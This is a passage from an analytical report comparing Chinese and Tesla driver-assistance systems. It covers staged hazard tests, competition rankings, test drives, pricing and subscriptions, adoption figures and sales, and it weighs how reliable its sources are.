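Soochow acknowledges most of these weaknesses, including uneven standards among the raters and the single sample behind each long drive. It says that it is not ranking the companies, but it places XPeng, Huawei and Li Auto in a "first tier", which is a loose ranking. The broker may also have had an interest in the result, because three weeks after publishing it, the same analyst, 黄 (2025), named XPeng as one of three preferred stocks in *汽车智能化10月投资策略*. That is not evidence of bias in the counts, and XPeng's results on the loop were hardly flattering.

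### Staged hazards

Road tests mostly measure ordinary driving, because dangerous events are rare. Dongchedi, a car platform backed by TikTok's owner ByteDance, staged dangerous events on closed public roads. In videos published in July 2025, it sent cars with driver assistance switched on towards stopped vehicles, roadworks and dummies. It needed real roads because navigation assistance only switches on where there is a route to follow.

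The six highway scenarios included a car ahead swerving away to reveal a stationary one, an unlit vehicle across two lanes at night, and a wild boar running into the road. Dongchedi ran nine city scenarios on a large roundabout and a street with junctions that had no traffic lights. These included children running out from behind scooters and a car reversing into the lane.

Most cars did badly. On the highway, 36 cars passed 44 of 183 runs (24%), and in the city, 26 cars passed 103 of 233 (44%), according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate*. Visor's *Someone conducted the mother of all self driving tech tests* and TeslaMagz break down the highway scores by model, and Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* adds the Aito M8. Li Auto also took part, but the table covers only the other five companies.

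| Company | Highway runs passed |
|---|---|
| Tesla | Model 3: 5 of 6; Model X: 5 of 6 |
| XPeng | G6: 3 of 6; P7+: 0 of 4 |
| Huawei's partners | Aito M9: 3 of 6; Luxeed R7: 3 of 6; Avatr 12: 2 of 6; Avatr 07: 2 of 5; Aito M7: 2 of 5; Aito M8: 1 of 6 |
| BYD | Denza Z9GT: 3 of 6; Seagull: 1 of 4; Song Pro: 0 of 4; Han L: 0 of 5 |
| Nio | ES6: 1 of 4; Onvo L60: 0 of 4; Firefly: 0 of 4 |

The cars made different numbers of runs because some were too damaged to continue and because Dongchedi entered only each brand's best car in some of the harder scenarios. The results of zero for the P7+ and three for the G6 therefore come from different sets of tests.

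In the city tests, the Tesla Model X again came first, passing eight of nine scenarios and failing only the one with a reversing car. The Model 3 passed five. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* puts the Luxeed R7 and Avatr 12, both with Huawei's system, second and third. XPeng's P7+ was one of 11 cars that hit the child dummies, and the Denza Z9 ran over another child dummy in the last scenario and kept going. When a scooter changed lanes in front of them, 62% of the cars failed, which is worrying because scooters are so common in China.

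The two Teslas together passed 10 of their 12 highway runs. With the field's average 24% chance of passing each run, they would do that well about once in 40,000 attempts, so luck alone is an implausible explanation. The lower rankings are much less certain. A car with a 50% chance of passing each scenario would pass at least five of six about 11% of the time, and one or none just as often. The Aito M7 avoided the truck at the night roadworks while the more expensive M9 did not, and the two Teslas failed different tests.

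#### The dispute over the method

The calculation for Tesla assumes that every car faced the same test, which critics disputed. Some bloggers said Dongchedi had varied the speed and following distance from model to model. A shorter following distance could decide a result, because the car has less time to brake when the vehicle ahead swerves away. Others suspected that people had interfered with some runs. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) also reports allegations that something had blocked the sensors.

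Dongchedi replied that it had tested all the cars under standardised conditions, with one attempt per scenario, and that the results applied only to those scenarios, not to a system's overall ability. But in the city video, the Model 3 drove into the lane for bicycles and pedestrians at the roundabout, then took the correct lane on a second try, which fits poorly with the claim of a single attempt. Dongchedi may have scored only one of the tries. It could answer the more serious complaint by publishing the speed and gap for every run.

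Huawei's partner brands declined to comment on the results. The state broadcaster CCTV first presented the test as a joint project, then edited its post to credit Dongchedi alone. Neither response is evidence that the test was fair or unfair.

#### Why Tesla came first here and last in Shanghai

TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) reported that Elon Musk, by contrast, promoted the result and stressed that Tesla had achieved it without local training data. Two months later, Tesla's car had the most takeovers of the ten cars on Soochow's loop. The two results are compatible because the tests required different skills.

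In Shanghai, the Model 3 had trouble with lane arrows, bus lanes and junction layouts, which vary from country to country. A network can still learn from foreign recordings to avoid a stationary truck, which looks much the same in Shanghai as in Texas. Raters at the broker Soochow found the car smooth and fairly quick, and Soochow linked its mistakes to the lack of large-scale training for China.

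Dongchedi scored its tests mainly on whether the car hit something. The Model 3 that entered the bicycle lane avoided a collision, and Electrek does not list that scenario among its failures. In Shanghai, the same mistake would normally have led to a takeover. A driver who has to correct the car's lane every kilometre might still value Tesla's reactions when a truck is blocking the road.

Dongchedi's tests also exposed a weakness common to systems that learn from human drivers, which is that they pick up bad habits. Lu Guangquan, a traffic-safety specialist at Beihang University, explained in the city video that a model trained on drivers who ignore priority at roundabouts will ignore it too. Local data still helps a car fit into Chinese traffic.

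The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute has since run a larger programme, testing more than 40 models in over 20 highway situations and more than 30 city ones, including pedestrians crossing and motorcycles cutting in. GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) reports thousands of tests and a marked overall improvement in the technology. It gives no scores for individual models, so the programme can't be used to check Dongchedi's ranking.

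### Competitions and tests from late 2025 and 2026

The website D1EV holds a recurring competition in different Chinese cities. Judges combine data from the cars with their own assessments of city driving, highway driving and parking, and a flawless run scores 100 points. Teams know the route in advance, though not what will happen on it, so they may be able to prepare for a difficult junction.

Global China EV's *Avatr, XPeng and NIO topped China’s smart-driving rankings in November 2025* (2025) gives the standings over six rounds. Avatr came first, XPeng's cars with lidar second, Nio third, Aito fourth and Li Auto eighth. XPeng's camera-only cars are listed 11th with 497.15 points and Tesla 13th with 504.20, so at least one of those entries must be wrong.

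XPeng's lidar cars averaged about seven points a round more than its camera-only cars. That is awkward for XPeng, which has moved away from lidar, but the competition predates the second-generation VLA, released in March 2026. The standings depend heavily on which rounds count. Nio rose from 12th to third in two months, partly because its worst result, 43 points in Nanjing, was no longer counted.

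By October 2026, the lead had passed to cars from Aion and Exeed, both using software from the robotaxi company WeRide. They averaged 96.86 and 92.81, ahead of cars with Huawei's and Momenta's systems. ITBear科技资讯's *文远知行包揽10月智驾大赛榜冠亚军 智驾大赛史上唯一“八冠王* (2026) reads like publicity for WeRide and gives no score for XPeng. Still, WeRide is outside the usual comparison, and its software beat some of the best-known systems in it, using cars that sell for around 100,000 yuan.

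The consultancy P3 published a broader evaluation in April 2026, with more than 300 test items. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that a Huawei-equipped Stelato S9T came first with 4.46 out of 5, followed by the XPeng P7 and the Li Auto i8. BYD's luxury brand Yangwang was sixth. GMT8 Press' *Assisted driving enters the large-scale implementation period* (2026) describes large differences between systems, especially in driving from one parking space to another. Without the other cars' scores, it is unclear how far XPeng was behind Huawei. Although P3 is a different organisation and used different tests, its order matches that of Soochow's loop, apart from the near-tie between XPeng and Li Auto.

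### Single drives

In spring 2026 a reporter tested XPeng's VLA 2.0 in Beijing for 40 minutes without taking over. Electrek's *Xpeng VLA 2.0 test drive* describes the car pushing into a tight gap in heavy traffic while the reporter nearly braked. The reporter, who owns a Tesla, thought the system felt like FSD v14.

If the traffic averaged 20 km/h, the car covered about 13 km. A system that averages one takeover every 5 km would complete a drive of that length without a takeover about 7% of the time, and one that averages a takeover every 15 km would do so about 40% of the time. The drive is mild evidence that XPeng had improved on its Shanghai result, but it is not enough to show that VLA 2.0 equals v14.

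Around the end of August, Phoenix's car-testing team drove an XPeng with the second-generation VLA and a Tesla through Beijing's evening rush hour, including narrow hutong lanes. *中美辅助驾驶北京晚高峰对决* (2026), a video posted on Sina, reports two takeovers for the XPeng and ten for the Tesla. Equal systems would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. The result agrees in direction with XPeng's own video from May. But the post carries a hashtag about He Xiaopeng and ends with one of his remarks about Chinese technology, so it may be closer to publicity than to an independent test.

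Chinese roads put the Tesla at a disadvantage in Beijing, but a test in Amsterdam that September took XPeng outside its home market. Reporters from the state news agency Xinhua and a Tesla owner drove both systems through the old town, among trams, cyclists and roadworks. Bianews's *小鹏特斯拉同台竞技，中国智驾达到全球新高度* (2026) calls the result about even, and this is probably the same foreign comparison that a blogger had declared an XPeng win. In one narrow street, the Tesla reversed twice before it got past some parked vehicles, while the XPeng got through on its first attempt. The article is openly patriotic and gives no takeover counts. If its description is fair, XPeng's advantage over Tesla shrinks considerably when neither car is in China.

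All these drives took place before Tesla's release of 4 December 2026, which AsiaOne describes as an upgrade of a product specific to China. Owners' first trips with it will also be single cases, but even one could be informative on the right route. If takeovers occur independently, a Tesla with the old average of 5.73 would complete Soochow's loop without one only about once in 300 tries, so a clean run would point to a large improvement. It would not show that Tesla had caught up with its rivals, because at their 2025 averages XPeng's car would manage a clean run about 22% of the time and Huawei's about 55%.

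## Prices, sales and use

### What buyers pay

XPeng once sold its driving software separately from the car. It later switched to charging only for the hardware, with no option fee or subscription. That policy lasted for years, according to 金融界's *小鹏图灵AI智驾拟2027年二季度向全球新购车用户提供订阅* (2026). In 2025 XPeng's cheapest car, the Mona M03, started at $16,800, or about 120,000 yuan, according to Recode China AI. City navigation came only with the Max version, which XPeng launched that May from 129,800 yuan, about 10,000 yuan above the entry price.

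In February 2025 BYD began including its God's Eye driver-assistance system in its cars at no extra cost, but God's Eye C, the free tier on its mass-market models, offers navigation assistance only on highways. City navigation requires God's Eye B, which adds lidar and which buyers must choose when they order the car. 智行汽车's *比原厂选装贵一倍多？* (2026) describes an unofficial team that sells the upgrade after purchase for 26,800 yuan, excluding installation, more than twice BYD's price.

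Tier B has since become available on very cheap cars. The 2026 Seagull, a city car, costs 90,900 yuan with it (天天值得买, 2026, *6.99万起!2026款海鸥首搭激光雷达上市，香吗?*). That is almost 40,000 yuan less than the Mona M03 Max cost at launch.

Most buyers of Huawei's package paid about 12,000 yuan in the first half of 2026, well below the list price of 36,000. Huawei discounted the package to 32,000 yuan, and carmakers such as Aito and Avatr subsidised roughly another 20,000, as 电动知家's *华为乾坤智驾涨价！* (2026) reports. Huawei also introduced a cheaper version, ADS Pro, for cars priced around 150,000 yuan. Nio and Li Auto charged no upfront fee. Nio lets a car's first owner use its system free for five years, and Li Auto included its software in the price of the car.

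In 2026 prices began to rise again. BYD raised the price of tier B from 9,900 to 12,000 yuan on 1 May and blamed the cost of memory chips, according to the blogger 星辰失控者 (2026) in *智驾成本腰斩！*. Huawei's discount ended on 1 July, and dealers expected the price after subsidies to reach about 15,000 yuan. 孙 (2026) reports in *华为乾崑智驾高阶包7月1日起调价* that Huawei also extended its accident cover to city and highway navigation, for up to three years if the customer orders in the second half of 2026.

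The table gives the terms for city navigation in early December 2026, except for Li Auto, whose entry describes its 2025 policy. The last column shows what each would add to the price of a 250,000-yuan car.

| Company | Terms | Added at purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 64,000 yuan once | 25.6% |
| Huawei ADS Max | 36,000 yuan once at list price, about 15,000 after subsidies, or 499 yuan a month | 14.4% at list price, 6% after subsidies |
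| BYD God's Eye B | About 12,000 yuan once, on models that offer it as an option | 4.8% |
| XPeng | Included, if the buyer orders before the subscription starts in 2027 | Nothing |
| Nio | Free for five years for the first owner, then 380 yuan a month; later owners pay from the start | Nothing |
| Li Auto | Included in the price of suitable cars (2025) | Nothing |

Tesla's package costs 64,000 yuan in China, which is expensive even compared with Huawei's list price. 刘 found that Tesla's Chinese page no longer listed the 32,000 yuan enhanced package, so buyers who want more than the standard cruise control and lane steering have to pay the full 64,000. In North America, Tesla stopped selling FSD outright in February 2026 and now charges $99 a month. The Chinese price would cover about seven years at that rate.

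Whether buying Huawei's system makes more sense than subscribing depends on the subsidy. The monthly fee adds up to the subsidized price of 15,000 yuan after two and a half years, but takes six years to reach the full price of 36,000 yuan.

### XPeng's planned subscription

On 25 November 2026 He Xiaopeng announced that XPeng would offer its driving system to new buyers worldwide by subscription from the second quarter of 2027. Anyone who orders a car before then keeps the current terms for life. XPeng will publish the price next year.

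He argued that a driving system is never finished, because the company has to keep training it after selling the car. XPeng spent 8.67 billion yuan on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, 31% more than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏图灵AI智驾2027年Q2起向全球新购车用户收费* (2026). That total also covers XPeng's cars and robots, so it overstates the cost of driving software. Still, a single payment at the time of sale poorly matches a cost that continues as long as the car is on the road.

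Nio's Li Bin agreed, and advised people who want an XPeng to buy one soon. 财联社's *图灵AI收费在即、智驾订阅模式加速普及* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only measures of a driving system that count are whether users will pay for it and how far it reduces accidents. A subscription would show whether users will pay, because owners who find the system tiresome can cancel. At present every buyer of a suitable car has the system, so XPeng learns little from how many people have it.

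Charging for this feature is difficult for XPeng because it has spent years teaching its customers to expect it at no extra cost. From mid-2027, new buyers will have to pay for software that owners of the previous year's cars get free, and BYD may still be selling city navigation for a single payment of 12,000 yuan. Nio's experience offers little guidance yet, since Li Bin said that its paying subscribers are mainly owners of used cars. Recode China AI cites a 2024 survey by the industry group China EV100 in which 90% of consumers were willing to pay extra for advanced driver assistance, and 30% would pay more than 10,000 yuan. But people are more willing to say they would pay than to do so, and the survey predates BYD's free tier.

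For several years, the subscription could also cover only part of XPeng's spending on AI training. If XPeng charged 380 yuan a month, as Nio does, it would need about 790,000 subscribers to cover the 300 million yuan a month that Liu said it was spending. That is nearly twice the number of cars it delivered in 2025. Existing owners will not pay the subscription, although XPeng will presumably keep updating their cars. In the short run, the subscription may help XPeng more by prompting people to order early to avoid it.

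### How many new cars have city navigation

Chinese buyers took delivery of about 3.02 million new cars with urban navigation assistance in the first nine months of 2026, 80% more than a year earlier and 23% of the market. This widely used figure comes from a survey by the research firm GGAI with 21世纪经济报道, *前三季度城区NOA最新排行出炉* (2026). It counts cars equipped with the feature, whether or not anyone activated or used it. Where the feature is optional, GGAI uses surveyed take-up rates to estimate how many buyers chose it.

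The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers (CAAM) gives lower totals for the same nine months, but two reports of its figures disagree. 中国制造's *1—9月城市NOA渗透率突破20%* (2026) reports 2.78 million cars, with Huawei in first place. 证券时报's *中汽协数据：2026年前三季度Momenta城市NOA搭载量持续领跑* reports 2.89 million, with Momenta in first place. For August alone, 中金在线's *城市NOA市场上演“三国杀* (2026) cites a count by D1EV, the website that runs the driving competition, in which Huawei leads and the supplier DeepRoute has overtaken Momenta.

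| Count of equipped cars | Period in 2026 | Cars | Market share of all such cars | Largest provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGAI | January–September | 3.02 million | 23.0% | Momenta, 632,200 |
| CAAM, in 中国制造 | January–September | 2.78 million | 21.0% | Huawei, 515,300 |
| CAAM, in 证券时报 | January–September | 2.89 million | Not given | Momenta, about 630,000 |
| D1EV | August | 427,000 | 27.9% | Huawei |

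Roughly a fifth to a quarter of new cars had the feature, based on totals that are close to each other. The share was rising, from 16.2% in the first quarter to 24.6% in the third in the lower CAAM series.

The rankings are much less reliable. According to 证券时报, Momenta equipped nearly 120,000 cars in September, more than Huawei and the next supplier combined. Momenta was third in August, and such a large jump in one month is hard to believe, so the counts probably use different rules for assigning cars to suppliers. Momenta's total of 630,000 also includes cars with a simpler function for regular commuting routes. Both CAAM articles read like publicity for the company they rank first.

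XPeng is not among GGAI's top three. Xiaomi ranked third with 286,700 cars, so by GGAI's count XPeng equipped fewer than that, or less than 9.5% of the total.

IT之家's *中国信通院：截至8月，国内约1500万辆乘用车具备NOA功能* (2026) reports a government research institute's estimate that about 15 million cars on the road in China had navigation assistance by August 2026. The estimate includes cars whose assistance works only on highways, such as those with BYD's free tier. It counts every car that has the function, whether or not the driver uses it.

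#### Momenta's 60% share

Momenta is often credited with 60.1% of the market. Recode China AI traces this figure, which covers January 2023 to October 2024, to ZoZo Auto Research. It is almost certainly not a share of all cars with navigation assistance, because so many of those cars came from carmakers with their own systems.

*2025城市NOA汽车辅助驾驶研究报告*, published by 中国汽车工业经济技术信息研究所, a research institute owned by CAAM, puts Momenta's share at 61.06% for January to November 2025, but only among outside suppliers. Carmakers' own systems, which the institute counts as including Huawei's Harmony alliance, accounted for 78.3% of the 3.129 million cars equipped with urban NOA. Momenta's 414,400 cars were therefore about 13% of the total.

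Momenta had about 21% of all equipped cars in the first nine months of 2026, based on GGAI's figures. Its 630,000 cars equal 42% of the 1.5 million that CAAM attributes to outside suppliers. That is well below the earlier 61%, possibly because CAAM changed which cars it includes in this group. Outside suppliers' share of the market rose from 22% to 52% between the two CAAM counts, which would be easier to explain if CAAM had moved some of Huawei's cars into the group in the newer count.

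### How much drivers use it

*Xpeng says Chinese drivers use its NGP assistance system* (The Daily Car News, 2026) reports XPeng's claim that drivers in China use the system for more than half the distance they drive. Gasgoo dates the figure to the first month after the full rollout of the second-generation VLA. XPeng's published claim does not define the total distance used to calculate the percentage. The natural choice is all the distance covered by cars with the new software, and leaving out owners who never switch the system on would raise the percentage.

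Even with the broadest denominator, the figure would be a poor measure of city use. If an owner drives 600 km a month on highways and 400 km in town, and uses the system for 80% of the highway distance and 10% of the town distance, the overall share is 520 km out of 1,000, or 52%. Yet the owner drives 90% of the town distance by hand. Owners also try new software out of curiosity in its first month, and some of that use may fade.

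Huawei's cars have covered 36% of their total distance with ADS switched on. XPeng's share is higher, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because Huawei's covers years of driving, much of it with older software. A fair comparison would use the same month for both companies and count only driving on city streets.

### Car sales

Tesla sold 389,905 cars in China in the first ten months of 2026, 15% fewer than a year earlier, while the country's electric-car sales fell by 4.7%, according to AsiaOne. If Tesla's sales had fallen at the same rate as the market, it would have sold about 437,000 cars, some 47,000 more than it did.

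Gasgoo's *XPENG Group Q2 Revenue hits 19.74 Billion Yuan, Gross Margin at 20.7%* (2026) reports that XPeng's second-quarter revenue rose 8% from a year earlier and 51.5% from the first quarter. Revenue appears to have risen again in the third quarter, to roughly 24 billion yuan, judging by XPeng's research spending, which was about 11.7% of revenue. Revenue is only a rough guide to deliveries in China, because it also includes exports and services to other carmakers and changes with the mix of models.

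Driver assistance may not explain the two trends. Hardly any Tesla owners had city navigation in 2025 either, and the Model Y was China's best-selling SUV for years without it. Rivals may have drawn buyers from Tesla in 2026 with better software, newer models, lower prices or larger screens. All of these changed at once, and most buyers judge a car as a whole.

Sales of a separately priced option are more revealing. A Seagull with city navigation costs 12,000 yuan more than the same version without it, so the share of buyers who pay the difference would show what the feature is worth to them. Tesla's December rollout could provide another comparison, because only one version of the current Model Y qualifies for now. If that version's sales rise relative to the others in early 2027, the new software will be a plausible reason, unless Tesla changes Model Y prices in the meantime.

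### Volkswagen as a customer

In November 2025 XPeng named Volkswagen as the first outside customer for its second-generation VLA, and said that Volkswagen had also chosen its Turing chip. Volkswagen's choice is better evidence of quality than XPeng's publicity, because a carmaker can inspect a driving system far more closely than an ordinary car buyer can, and Volkswagen's reputation will suffer if the system drives badly.

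Volkswagen has a financial interest in XPeng, though. It agreed in 2023 to invest about $700 million for a stake of nearly 5%, and the two companies were already developing cars together. Volkswagen also uses other suppliers. 证券时报 lists two models from its joint venture with SAIC, the ID. ERA 9X and 8X, among the cars that use Momenta's software. Recode China AI reports that Volkswagen's venture with FAW puts a system from Zhuoyu, a company spun off from the drone maker DJI, into petrol cars, and that Volkswagen is developing another system with the chip designer Horizon Robotics. Volkswagen evidently considers XPeng's system and at least two others good enough to sell in its own cars.
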